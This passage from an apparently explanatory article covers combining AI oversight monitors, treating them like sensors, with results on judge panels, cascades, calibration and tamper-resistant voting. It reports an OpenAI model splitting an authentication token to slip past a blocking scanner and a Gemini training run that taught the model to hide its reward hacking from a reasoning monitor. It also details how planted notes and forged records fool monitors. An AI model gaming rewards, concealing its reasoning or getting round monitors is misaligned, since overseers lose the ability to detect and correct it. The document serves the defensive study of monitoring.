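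Every one of the best panels combined models from different companies. Averaging different models consistently beat averaging repeated runs of one model, and two cheap models often beat one expensive model. According to Apollo, averaging repeated runs cancels a model's random variation but not its bias, whereas different models may have opposite biases. Two of Apollo's examples show the benefit and limits of combining models. In one, an agent ran a full production pipeline when asked only to fix a bug and write tests. In the other, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, although anyone can see tokens of this type.

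| Rating | Production pipeline | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Average of the three models | 6 | 3.7 |

The average rating is not the closest in either case, but it avoids GPT-5.5's large error on the token. Its mean error over the two cases is 1.8, lower than Claude's 2.0 and GPT-5.5's 3.0 but higher than Gemini's 1.5.

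There are several reasons to treat Apollo's gains as upper limits. Apollo chose the best panels on the same data it used to score them. The reference ratings also came from a process that combined several AI models, so a panel's average may match them more closely than any single model does, even if the panel is no more accurate. Apollo's staff agreed with 99 of the 100 reference ratings they checked by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. A company could also correct a judge that is consistently too lenient by comparing it with labelled cases, without paying for a second judge. That could lower the judge's average error but wouldn't change how it ranks cases, so the small rise from 0.90 to 0.92 is the better evidence for combining judges.

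Model families mattered more in Apollo Research's test than in Jha's and Kohli's. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between two GPT models, but Apollo found no comparable pattern among Gemini models. One possible reason is that a severity rating depends partly on how strict a model is, which its developer influences, while the presence of a planted backdoor is a matter of fact.

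Other successes also came from combining models of similar quality. Ali's two best models on SuperGPQA scored 69.0% and 67.9%, and combining them with equal weights raised accuracy to 70.8%. On GPQA Diamond, however, combining the two best models did not raise accuracy at any weighting. Chen compared panels of three similarly accurate models with a vote among three answers from the best model alone. The mixed panels were 2.7 points more accurate on average and did better in all 60 ways of dividing up the sampled answers. On the mathematics problems, the advantage fell to 2.0 points and was no longer statistically significant.

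Tuning the weights can also turn a loss into a small gain. With equal weights, Ali's pairs of models scored 0.77 points lower on SuperGPQA, on average, than the stronger model in each pair. When Ali chose a weight for each pair using 40% of the questions, with the option of ignoring the weaker model, the pairs scored 0.51 points higher than the stronger model on the remaining 60%.

### Choosing a baseline in practice

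If a company knows which of its monitors is best, then on current evidence, using that monitor alone will probably work better than combining it with weaker ones in a plain vote or average. Combining two or three monitors of nearly equal quality is worth testing, but the gains measured so far are only a few points.

Identifying the best monitor requires labelled cases that resemble real use. In Jha's tests this was fairly easy, because the monitors' ranking hardly changed when other AI models wrote the backdoors (the rank correlation was 0.95). In Kim's tests the best member on one half of the questions was not always the best on the other half, which is why panels won more often against a member chosen in advance. A company without such cases may end up with a mediocre monitor. A panel can help protect against that, and comparing the panel with its average member is informative in this situation.

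Cost can also change the answer. Koran and colleagues compared five calls to a small model with one call to a larger model at a similar price. Jha's best three-model panel roughly matched one of its members, but required running all three. A panel might still be worthwhile if the strongest monitor is too expensive to run on every action, but that comparison has to include the price of each option.

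None of these studies settles the question for deployed monitors. Jha tested only single programs with planted backdoors, using open models of at most 32 billion parameters, which are weaker than the monitors companies deploy. The average recall also covers false-alarm rates up to 10%, and a panel could rank differently at the far lower rates a busy company could handle. Apollo's sessions are more realistic, but the failures in them are artificial. The results from Kim, Chen, Ali and Kohli concern questions and text comparisons, where the right answers are known and nobody is trying to hide anything.

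The members of each panel also worked from the same material. Jha's monitors all read the same program, and Apollo's judges all read the same session record. This is like having several programs analyse one camera image for a robot. The peg-inserting robot benefited most from adding a force sensor to its camera, and neither study tested an equivalent. Koran and colleagues suggested that panels might be more robust if they included signals from sources other than language models, but they had not tested this, and Jha's panels did not include such signals either.

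## At which level should AI oversight signals be combined?

A company that monitors an AI agent can record the request, the agent's written reasoning, its actions and outside evidence such as vendor records. It can combine these signals at the same three levels used in robot sensor fusion. In early fusion, one monitor reads all the material together. In feature-level fusion, one classifier receives numbers extracted from several signals, such as probe outputs and features of the text. In decision-level fusion, separate monitors each return a score or verdict, and a rule combines them.

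The best level depends partly on how the signals are related. Cooperative signals reveal a problem only when compared, so one monitor should read them together. Redundant signals from separate sources are often better read by separate monitors, because a forged invoice, for example, then misleads only the monitor that reads it.

### One monitor reads everything

Early fusion is easier for a language model than for a robot, since requests, reasoning, actions and records are usually all text. The company still has to match up the pieces of text that belong together. If a log mixes up two invoices, the monitor will compare the reasoning about one with the payment for the other.

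The main benefit of early fusion is that a monitor can detect mismatches between signals. Suppose an agent pays suppliers X and Y equally often, and in every fraud its reasoning names one supplier while the money goes to the other. The reasoning names X in half of the honest cases and half of the frauds, and the payment goes to X equally often in both, so each signal alone has a likelihood ratio of 1. Separate monitors therefore each contribute log 1 = 0, and no weighting of their scores can detect the fraud. A monitor that reads both the reasoning and the payment can detect every fraud.

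Unacceptable behavior can also be spread over several actions that may each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, until a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them while its program was running, so the complete token never reached the scanner.

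OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that reads the agent's full sequence of actions and can pause the session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds of incident, because the replay used the kinds that had prompted the safeguards.

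### What a partial view leaves out

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) analyses what a monitor loses by reading an agent's reasoning but not its action. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the action and Y the property the monitor is looking for, such as whether a payment is fraudulent. The loss depends on

I(Y; O | X, Z)

This is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the action reduces uncertainty about Y once the prompt and reasoning are known. It is large only if the reasoning leaves several actions open and the right verdict depends on which one the agent takes.

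For example, suppose the reasoning ends with "pay the invoice" and 10% of such payments go to a wrong account. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits

Reading the account number removes all of the uncertainty. If the reasoning already gives the account number and the agent always uses that number, reading the action adds no information.

Conversely, a monitor that reads only the prompt and action misses I(Y; Z | X, O), the information about Y that only the reasoning contains. This can matter when Y concerns the agent's aim. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without access to the reasoning, using records of agents in ControlArena, a collection of test environments for AI control. Access helped when an agent revealed a hidden side task in its reasoning but not in its actions. The main tests still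 used actions alone, because the reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what drives the agent's behaviour.

Mutual information is never negative, so extra material can't make an ideal monitor worse. Real monitors come with no such guarantee.

### A test of separate and joint reading

Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful answers despite its safeguards, includes a fairly direct comparison of checking prompts and answers separately and checking them together. The earlier system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. An answer in coded language can look harmless to a classifier that doesn't read the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt.

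They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public dataset, and had people try to jailbreak them. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
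| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |

Testers also found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions against the older system, which took an average of 27 hours each. They found only one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

The result favours joint reading, but not conclusively. Given its share of the queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time even if the two systems were equally robust. It also cost about 50% more to run and used a larger model than the older system to read the answers, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model rather than from reading the prompt and answer together. The two systems protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much.

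### More context can mislead a monitor

In early fusion, one misleading input may affect how the monitor interprets the others. For example, a plausible explanation from the agent can make a suspicious action look reasonable.

*No One Monitor Fits All*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found this problem in tests of five models, five monitoring strategies and two types of task. On tasks where agents could exploit flaws in how their work was scored, the agents' reasoning sometimes misled the monitors. The strategy with the best average result was blind debate, in which a judge reads other models' arguments about the case but not the agent's own record.

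The best strategy depended heavily on the monitor and the task. GPT-5 did well by reading the record directly. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUC by 0.31. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a random bad case a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect ranking. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained less from every strategy. A company therefore has to test a strategy with its own monitor on its own tasks rather than rely on the average result alone.

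Hiding the agent's explanation is one possible remedy, but it also hides any mismatch between the explanation and the action.

### One classifier for several sets of features

A probe that reads several layers of a model uses feature-level fusion. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version that joins the activations from the chosen layers into one long vector ψ. The probe then calculates

probability of harm = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

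where W contains one learned weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model produces a new vector for every token, a word or part of a word. During training, the researchers average the value inside the brackets over several consecutive tokens, so that one unusual token is less likely to get a harmless answer flagged.

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a similar design to judge the quality of text. It ranks a small model's layers by how well their features predict the right rating, joins features from the best layers, and trains a simple classifier on them. In both designs, the joined features come from one model processing one text. This is more like extracting several kinds of features from the same image than adding a force sensor to a camera.

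Feature-level fusion can use information that never appears in the text, and it takes little extra compute when the model has already calculated the activations. But a simple classifier may be unable to compare its inputs. In the supplier example, suppose a linear classifier receives only the supplier named in the reasoning and the supplier paid. It adds *a* points if the reasoning names X or *b* if it names Y, then *c* points if the payment goes to X or *d* if it goes to Y. The two honest combinations score *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, while the two fraudulent ones score *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Both pairs have the same total, so the classifier cannot score both frauds above both honest payments.

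A more flexible network could learn the comparison. A linear probe could also work if it reads activations from a model that has already compared the two suppliers, but then the model has done the fusion.

A jointly trained classifier could also neglect an input, as Lu and colleagues' robot policies neglected the camera. An engineer can test for this by replacing one input with values from another case and checking how much the score changes. The classifier also needs retraining when a new version of the agent produces different activations. With separate monitors, the engineer would only need to replace the probe and recalibrate its score.

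### Turning scores into evidence

Combining separate scores preserves the disagreement between monitors, which a single joint score may hide. But a given score has to mean the same thing from every monitor. Apollo Research found that models use the same severity scale very differently. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a 2 to a session that GPT-5.4 rated 7.

To make scores comparable, the company can run each monitor on labelled cases and calculate a likelihood ratio for each range of scores:

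likelihood ratio = share of bad actions with this score / share of harmless actions with this score

The table does this for two invented monitors that score actions from 1 to 10.

| Monitor and score | Bad actions | Harmless actions | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, 1–3 | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | −1.50 |
| Lenient, 4–6 | 40% | 9% | 4.4 | +1.49 |
| Lenient, 7–10 | 40% | 1% | 40 | +3.69 |
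| Strict, 1–3 | 5% | 50% | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Strict, 4–6 | 15% | 30% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Strict, 7–10 | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | +1.39 |

A 5 from the lenient monitor is slightly stronger evidence of a bad action than an 8 from the strict one. If both monitors give an action a 5, the average is 5 and the logarithms add up to +0.80. If the lenient monitor gives another action a 2 and the strict one gives it a 10, the average is 6 but the logarithms add up to −0.12. Averaging the raw scores would put these two actions in the wrong order.

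Calibrating high scores takes many harmless test cases. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 10 to 60% of bad actions and to none of 1,000 harmless ones. The true share of harmless actions that score 10 could still be as high as 0.3%, so the data support a likelihood ratio of about 200, even though the observed ratio is infinite. Treating a 10 as proof that an action is bad would let one monitor override all the others.

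### What miscalibration does to a sum

Some miscalibration is harmless. If a monitor adds the same amount to every log-likelihood ratio, all the totals rise equally, so the ranking of actions stays the same and the company can correct the error by moving the threshold.

Exaggerated scores are worse, because a monitor that triples every log-likelihood ratio gets three times its proper weight. Suppose one monitor's evidence favours an action being bad by 5 to 1, and another's favours it being harmless by 20 to 1. Together they favour harmless by 4 to 1. If the first monitor triples its log-likelihood ratio, its 5 becomes 125, and the combined result favours bad by about 6 to 1. Tripling does not change how the monitor ranks actions, so a test of its ranking would not reveal the problem.

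Monitors that state probabilities cause a different difficulty, because each probability already includes how common bad actions are. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and two calibrated monitors with independent errors each put the chance of fraud at 10%. Each has raised the odds from 1 in 99 to 1 in 9, a likelihood ratio of 11. The combined odds are therefore

(1/99) × 11 × 11 = 1.22

which is a probability of 55%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 10%. Multiplying the stated odds gives 1/81, or about 1.2%, because this counts the rarity of fraud twice. Two warnings would then lower the estimate instead of raising it.

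If monitors share errors, their combined scores can overstate the evidence, even when each monitor is perfectly calibrated. With enough labelled cases, the company could train a small model to combine the scores and account for these shared errors. This approach falls between decision-level and feature-level fusion because it uses finished scores as features.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

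Labelled cases are scarce, so it would be useful to estimate each monitor's accuracy from the verdicts alone. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating how often clinicians make errors when nobody knows the correct answers. Applied to monitors, it works as follows:

1. Use the majority verdict on each action as a provisional label.
2. Estimate each monitor's recall and false-alarm rate from these labels, along with the share of bad actions.
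3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each action is bad, with the same sum of log-likelihood ratios as for the jam detectors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the provisional labels, until the results stop changing.

A simpler case shows why agreement contains information about accuracy. Suppose every monitor is equally accurate on bad and harmless actions, and their errors are independent. For a monitor with accuracy p, let c = 2p − 1. Two monitors then agree with probability (1 + c₁c₂)/2. With three monitors there are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies. If g is twice an agreement rate minus 1, monitor A's accuracy follows from

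c_A² = g_AB × g_AC / g_BC

Suppose A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 70% of the time. A agrees with each of the others on 66% of actions, and B and C agree on 58%. The formula gives c_A² = 0.32 × 0.32/0.16 = 0.64, so c_A is 0.8 and A's estimated accuracy is 90%, which matches its true accuracy.

The method needs independent errors. Suppose B and C share a weakness and agree on 80% of actions, while everything else stays the same.

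| Monitor | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 71% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 89% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 89% |

The method now ranks the best monitor last. If the company uses these estimates as weights, the panel follows B and C whenever they agree, and follows A only when they don't. The panel is right 78% of the time, compared with 90% for A alone. The A321's computers made a similar mistake with the two frozen sensors.

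With three monitors, the wrong answer fits the agreement rates perfectly, so they don't reveal the error. Four monitors give six agreement rates for four unknown accuracies, so a poor fit may reveal an error. A small labelled sample is a better safeguard, because on 50 checked actions A would typically be right about 45 times and B about 35.

The formula also cannot distinguish three good monitors from three that are usually wrong, because both groups can agree equally often. The company has to assume that most of its monitors do better than chance.

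### A cheap monitor decides what an expensive one reads

In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute checks every action and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate monitor that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images, where a quick check rejected most of the regions that contained nothing of interest.

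Suppose a company can use a cheap monitor and an expensive one to check 100,000 actions, 100 of which are bad. The cheap monitor catches 90% of bad actions and flags 10% of harmless ones. The expensive monitor catches 95% and flags 0.5%, but costs 100 times as much per action. The table is calculated as if their errors were independent. In the table's last row, the company has lowered the cheap monitor's threshold, so it catches 98% of bad actions and flags 25% of harmless ones.

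| System | Bad actions caught | Harmless actions flagged at the end | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive monitor checks everything | 95 | 500 | 100% |
| Cascade | 85.5 | 50 | 11% |
| Cascade with a perfect expensive monitor | 90 | 0 | 11% |
| Cascade with a lower first threshold | 93.1 | 125 | 26% |

The cheap monitor misses 10 bad actions, and the expensive one never receives them, so even a perfect expensive monitor can't raise the cascade's recall above 90%. Lowering the cheap monitor's threshold raises recall more than perfecting the expensive monitor would, though it more than doubles the cost.

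A cascade is a form of unanimity rule, so shared false alarms do more damage than shared misses. If the expensive monitor misses only actions that the cheap one also misses, the cascade catches 90 bad actions instead of 85.5. But if the cheap monitor forwards every harmless action that the expensive one would wrongly flag, there are still 500 false alarms, as many as if the expensive monitor checked every action. The company should measure the expensive monitor's false-alarm rate on the cases that actually reach it, which tend to be the hard ones.

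Misses at the first stage are also hard to find. The 10 missed actions are among 89,920 that the first-stage monitor did not flag, so a random audit of 1,000 of these has only about a one in ten chance of finding any. Tests with planted attacks measure the monitor's recall more efficiently, but only for attacks that resemble the planted ones.

A more flexible system can decide which monitors to run on each action. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua et al., 2025) uses likelihood ratios to divide a fixed budget between running monitors and intervening. In a code-review test, this method more than doubled recall compared with a naive baseline.

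### What laboratories run

Anthropic tested a cascade of two exchange classifiers, the first using about a third as much compute per exchange as the second. Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. About 10% of traffic went on to the second. Testers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, or 0.9 per 100,000, the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. However, experts outside the main testing programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find jailbreaks that worked on all the target questions.

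The cascade reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from using a more efficient second classifier. The first classifier used about 77% of the remaining computation because it had to process everything. Anthropic's next design therefore used a probe for the first stage, because it reuses activations the model already computes.

The second stage of that design combines a probe's score with the score from a separate language-model classifier. On recorded jailbreaks, the probes appeared to detect different signals from the classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the combination can be more robust than either alone. Koran and colleagues had suggested this kind of mixed panel. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites similar evidence that probes do better than language models against attacks written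 in cipher.

The complete system uses all three levels of fusion because its classifiers read whole exchanges, its probes can combine several layers, and its second stage combines separate scores. On real traffic it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the original system, and it used less than a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that consistently produced highly detailed answers to all the target questions. These tests involved users seeking harmful information, so they do not show how well the design would detect an agent that misbehaves on its own.

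OpenAI's internal system is aimed at that second problem. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response:

| Layer | Component |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | Model-based reviewer |
| 2 | Investigative agent |
| 3 | Automated investigation |

This order resembles a cascade, with probes that take little compute at the start and people at the end. If the reviewer saw only cases that the probes had flagged, the system's recall could not exceed the probes' recall. OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. The recorded and simulated cases are more efficient for measuring this limit, because the testers already know which cases the probes should flag.

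## What changes when a monitor can be influenced?

Most robot fusion methods assume that a sensor's faults do not depend on what it is measuring. Glare can hide a hole from the camera, but it doesn't occur selectively on attempts where the force probe will also fail. The Chair–Varshney rule relies directly on this assumption because it gives every detector a fixed recall and false-alarm rate.

For AI monitors, the assumption can fail in at least three ways. An attacker can tamper with what a monitor reads. Training a model can remove the signs a monitor looks for. And agents that share a job may each check less than they would alone.

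### Sets of monitors that fail together

A recall of 90% is an average over past cases, but an attacker who knows the monitors can keep trying inputs until one gets through and then reuse it. Zanolini therefore describes a panel by the sets of monitors that a single attack can fool together, instead of by error rates. The idea comes from distributed computing, where engineers list the groups of computers that may fail at the same time.

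A payment monitor can err by approving a fraud or by blocking a correct payment. One list therefore contains the sets of monitors that an attack can cause to approve a fraud, and a second list contains the sets that an attack can cause to block a correct payment. A rule for combining the monitors' verdicts is safe if it never approves a fraud and live if it approves every correct payment.

An attacker's two main tools are forging records and planting notes, which are text meant to persuade or instruct a monitor. A forged record misleads every monitor that reads it, toward either blocking or approving. In Zanolini's tests, notes could get many language models to block a payment but rarely to approve one. Notes have no effect on a rule engine.

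### An example with three monitors

Suppose three monitors check each payment, one against the invoice, one against the company's vendor record and one against the supplier's portal. An attacker can either forge one record or plant one note that every monitor sees. The company approves a payment if at least two monitors do. The table, adapted from Zanolini's example, shows which monitors approve in two versions of this panel. In the first, a language model reads the invoice and rule engines check the other two sources. In the second, language models read the invoice and the portal, and a rule engine checks the vendor record.

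| Situation | One model, two rule engines | Two models, one rule engine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct payment, planted note | Both engines | Vendor-record engine only |
| Correct payment, forged vendor record | Invoice model and portal engine | Both models |
| Fraud, forged vendor record | Vendor-record engine only | Vendor-record engine only |

With two rule engines, every correct payment gets two approvals and the fraud gets only one, so the rule is both safe and live. With one rule engine, a correct payment with a planted note gets the same verdicts as a fraud with a forged vendor record. Approving lets the fraud through, and refusing lets anyone who can plant a note block a payment. Different weights would not help, because any rule has to give the same answer to identical verdicts.

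The general condition is that a set from the approval list and a set from the blocking list must never together contain every monitor. In the panel with one rule engine, a forgery can fool the engine into approving and a note can fool both models into blocking, so the two sets together contain all three monitors. The condition applies even if the two attacks never happen on the same payment, because the company fixes its rule in advance and the rule has to work for both.

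### Twelve monitors on three sources

Zanolini tested this on twelve monitors, each combining one of four small language models with one of the three sources. The models come from the Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma families and have about 4 to 9 billion parameters. Every monitor also read the request, the payment details and the agent's justification, a free-text note that the agent attaches to the payment. An attacker could therefore reach all twelve monitors through the justification, but only four through any one source.

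Another language model acted as the attacker, rewriting each note many times and keeping the most effective version. An attack counted as fooling a monitor if the monitor gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments tested.

Zanolini pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks before querying any model. A pilot put every set of fooled monitors on a single list. Two of these sets together contained all twelve monitors. Under the classical theory, no rule can then be both safe and live, so the planned larger study did not go ahead. But both sets consisted of monitors fooled into blocking, and neither attack could get a fraud approved. This led to the two separate lists, which needed a new pre-registered test with new payments and attacks.

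In this second test, the sets of monitors fooled into approving were exactly the three groups that shared a source. On 99.9% of 3,120 attempted frauds, all the monitors that wrongly approved read the same source. No note in the justification got its target monitors to approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used to develop that note.

The sets of monitors fooled into blocking correct payments were much larger, with 8 to 10 in each, and included several model families and sources. Zanolini counted how many of 38 notes made each family block at least half of the correct payments, regardless of which family the attacker had targeted. The count was 38 for Ministral, 17 for Qwen, 9 for Llama and 0 for Gemma.

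A company could not have predicted these joint failures from ordinary errors. Pairs of monitors that shared a source tended to fail together under attack (rank correlation 0.70). Joint failure had almost no correlation with sharing a base model (0.01) and a weak negative one with making the same errors on untampered payments (−0.11). The last figure may be imprecise, since the monitors made few errors on untampered payments. Still, it is a reason not to use correlations from ordinary test questions to predict how a panel will behave under attack.

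### Counting sources instead of votes

Marzullo's interval method assumes that up to f of n sensors are faulty, and they can be any f. If an attack can make any f monitors approve a bad payment or reject a correct one, a rule must require at least f + 1 approvals to block every bad payment. An attack on a correct payment may leave only n − f approvals, so a rule that also approves every correct payment needs n ≥ 2f + 1. Three monitors can therefore tolerate one that fails, as in the panel with two rule engines.

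This method of counting fails for the twelve monitors because no fixed number of approvals can both stop fraud and let correct payments through. One forged source can produce four approvals of a fraud, so a safe rule must require at least five. But every set on the blocking list leaves at most four monitors to approve a correct payment, so the same rule would reject that payment.

Which monitors approve matters more than how many. If two monitors read different sources, a single forgery cannot explain both approvals. Zanolini's rule therefore approves a payment when the approving monitors have read at least two sources between them, however few monitors there are. This is close to Marzullo's assumption, with sources in place of sensors. At most one of three sources is assumed to be forged, so two have to agree.

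Weighted votes can fail where this rule works. Suppose a note can make any three of the four model families block a payment on every source. The remaining family still has one monitor on each source, so the two-source rule approves the payment. For a weighted vote to approve it too, each family's weight must reach the threshold by itself. The lightest family has at most a quarter of the total weight, so the threshold can be no higher than that. But the monitors on the heaviest source have at least a third of the total, so whatever the weights, forging that source would be enough to get a payment approved.

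The next table compares three rules on attacks that Zanolini had not used to set their weights or thresholds. The log-odds vote weights each monitor by its past accuracy, much like the Chair–Varshney rule, and was the best vote on the training data. The last column shows the most damaging attack a simulated attacker could choose against each rule from the study's 84 types.

| Rule | Correct payments blocked | Blocked under the worst attack |
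|---|---|---|
| Approvers have read two sources | 0.9% | 10% |
| Log-odds vote | 7.4% | 60% |
| Majority vote | 57.1% | 100% |

The two-source rule and the log-odds vote were equally safe, each approving about 0.1% of frauds. The 95% interval for the difference in blocked payments was 3.3 to 9.8 percentage points. Most test payments were under attack, so a company would block far fewer in normal operation. Majority voting did badly because it needs seven approvals, and many notes left only two to four approvals.

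The advantage shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points when the test used notes aimed at a model family left out of the training data, and it fell below the pre-registered minimum of 5 points for three of the four families. The remaining frauds got through when one stray approval from another source was added to the approvals from the forged source. Requiring two approvals from outside any single source stopped these frauds but also blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

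### The worst-case test failed

The two-source rule is live only if every blocking attack leaves approving monitors on at least two sources. Zanolini had predicted that this condition would hold for all the measured attacks, but a note aimed at Gemma broke it by fooling ten of the twelve monitors into blocking. The two that still approved, one Qwen and one Gemma monitor, both read the same source, the invoice. A forged invoice could make the same two approve a fraud, so no rule over these twelve monitors can be both safe and live against all the measured attacks. Six notes written to break the condition, each aimed at two model families, had failed.

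The worst-case claim for the twelve monitors is therefore a negative result under the study's pre-registered criterion. This does not invalidate the lower average rate of blocked payments, which the study tested as a separate hypothesis.

The condition held again once the study added a rule engine that checks the vendor record. Under the note that had broken the condition, the two invoice readers and the engine still approved, so the approvals covered two sources. With thirteen monitors, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote. The study had planned this larger panel, including the engine, in advance.

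The repair holds only for the attacks tried so far. When Zanolini reused old notes on new payments, one note fooled a set of nine monitors that was not on the measured list. The three remaining monitors happened to read three different sources, so the two-source rule would still have worked. If a note persuaded every language model to block a correct payment, only the rule engine would still approve it, so the two-source rule would block it. To keep approving correct payments when an attacker can forge b records and persuade every model, a company needs 2b + 1 monitors that cannot be persuaded, each reading an independent record.

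The company needs a language model because an invoice may be an e-mail, and a rule engine cannot judge a contract clause or decide whether a payment looks like a duplicate. Zanolini concedes that three rule engines would suffice if all three sources were structured tables.

### Stronger models resist notes but not forgeries

Zanolini later tested five frontier-class models on a sample of the pilot's payments, in a test that was not pre-registered. The table shows how often each model blocked a correct payment because of a note in the justification. All the notes had been written to target the small models.

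| Model | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 | 15% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% |

Gemma, the smallest model, resisted notes much better than DeepSeek, so resistance did not simply increase with size. DeepSeek also rewrote notes to target Opus, but they fooled it in none of 640 verdicts. That search cost about $76, so a better-funded attacker might do better. Forged records, however, fooled every frontier-class model that read them.

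Counting sources helps most when an attacker can persuade some of the monitors but not all of them. With only Opus and Astra as monitors, the two-source rule and several voting rules all made no errors. With only DeepSeek, the best rule blocked about a third of correct payments, because one note could persuade the model on every source.

Unlike Astra, Argon and DeepSeek, Opus also rejected 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained an apparent trace of tampering, even though the text gave no instruction and Opus found that the payment details matched. Suppose two models read the invoice and the portal, each independently refuses 30% of correct payments, and a rule engine approves them based on the vendor record. The two-source rule would then approve 91% of correct payments, because only one model has to agree with the engine. Requiring all three approvals would approve 49%.

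All these results come from one artificial payment task. Before testing attacks, Zanolini changed the prompt to make monitors compare the payment field by field, and thinks this plausibly explains why notes so rarely led them to approve frauds. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that persuasive text can make monitors of coding agents let harmful actions pass. Where that happens, the monitors fooled into approving would no longer be confined to one source, so two approvals from different sources would be weaker evidence.

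### Robot remedies against tampering

The sensor practice that carries over best to monitors is removing shared causes of failure. Engineers route cables apart so that one accident cannot cut both, and a company can give its monitors different records. The company can also remove a shared route for attacks. When Zanolini hid the justification from the twelve monitors, no attack fooled any of them on half of the payments. This is like shielding a sensor from dirt, but it also removes any useful information in the justification.

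Testing each reading against its expected error helps much less when an attacker can forge the reading. A forged account number looks as normal as a real one, so the test finds no unusually large error. Comparing sources still reveals that something is wrong. But if an attacker forges two of three sources in the same way, the comparison will favour the forgeries, as the A321's computers favoured the frozen sensors.

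Stopping on any sign of trouble can help the attacker. An industrial robot stops if either door switch signals an open door, and the equivalent for AI monitors is to require approval from every monitor. In the pilot, that rule blocked 98.5% of correct payments. Escalating blocked payments to a person prevents some of the harm, but an attacker who can trigger many escalations can use up the reviewers' time.

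The beta factor, which industrial safety uses to allow for common-cause failures, also loses its usual meaning, because it depends on shared faults occurring at a stable rate. If two monitors read the same invoices, an attacker who forges those invoices controls that rate.

### How training can silence a signal

A monitor can also lose its signal without anyone tampering with its input. Many models are trained with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Sometimes a model learns to reward hack, which means it finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can often catch this because the model writes about the shortcut.

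Suppose developers start subtracting from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. In an invented example, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average and a shortcut earns 1, but mentioning the shortcut costs 0.5. The average rewards are then:

- honest attempt: 0.6
- shortcut mentioned in the reasoning: 0.5
- shortcut not mentioned: 1

The penalty makes a shortcut that the model openly discusses earn less reward than an honest attempt, but an unmentioned shortcut still earns the most. Training can therefore teach the model to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning.

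Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

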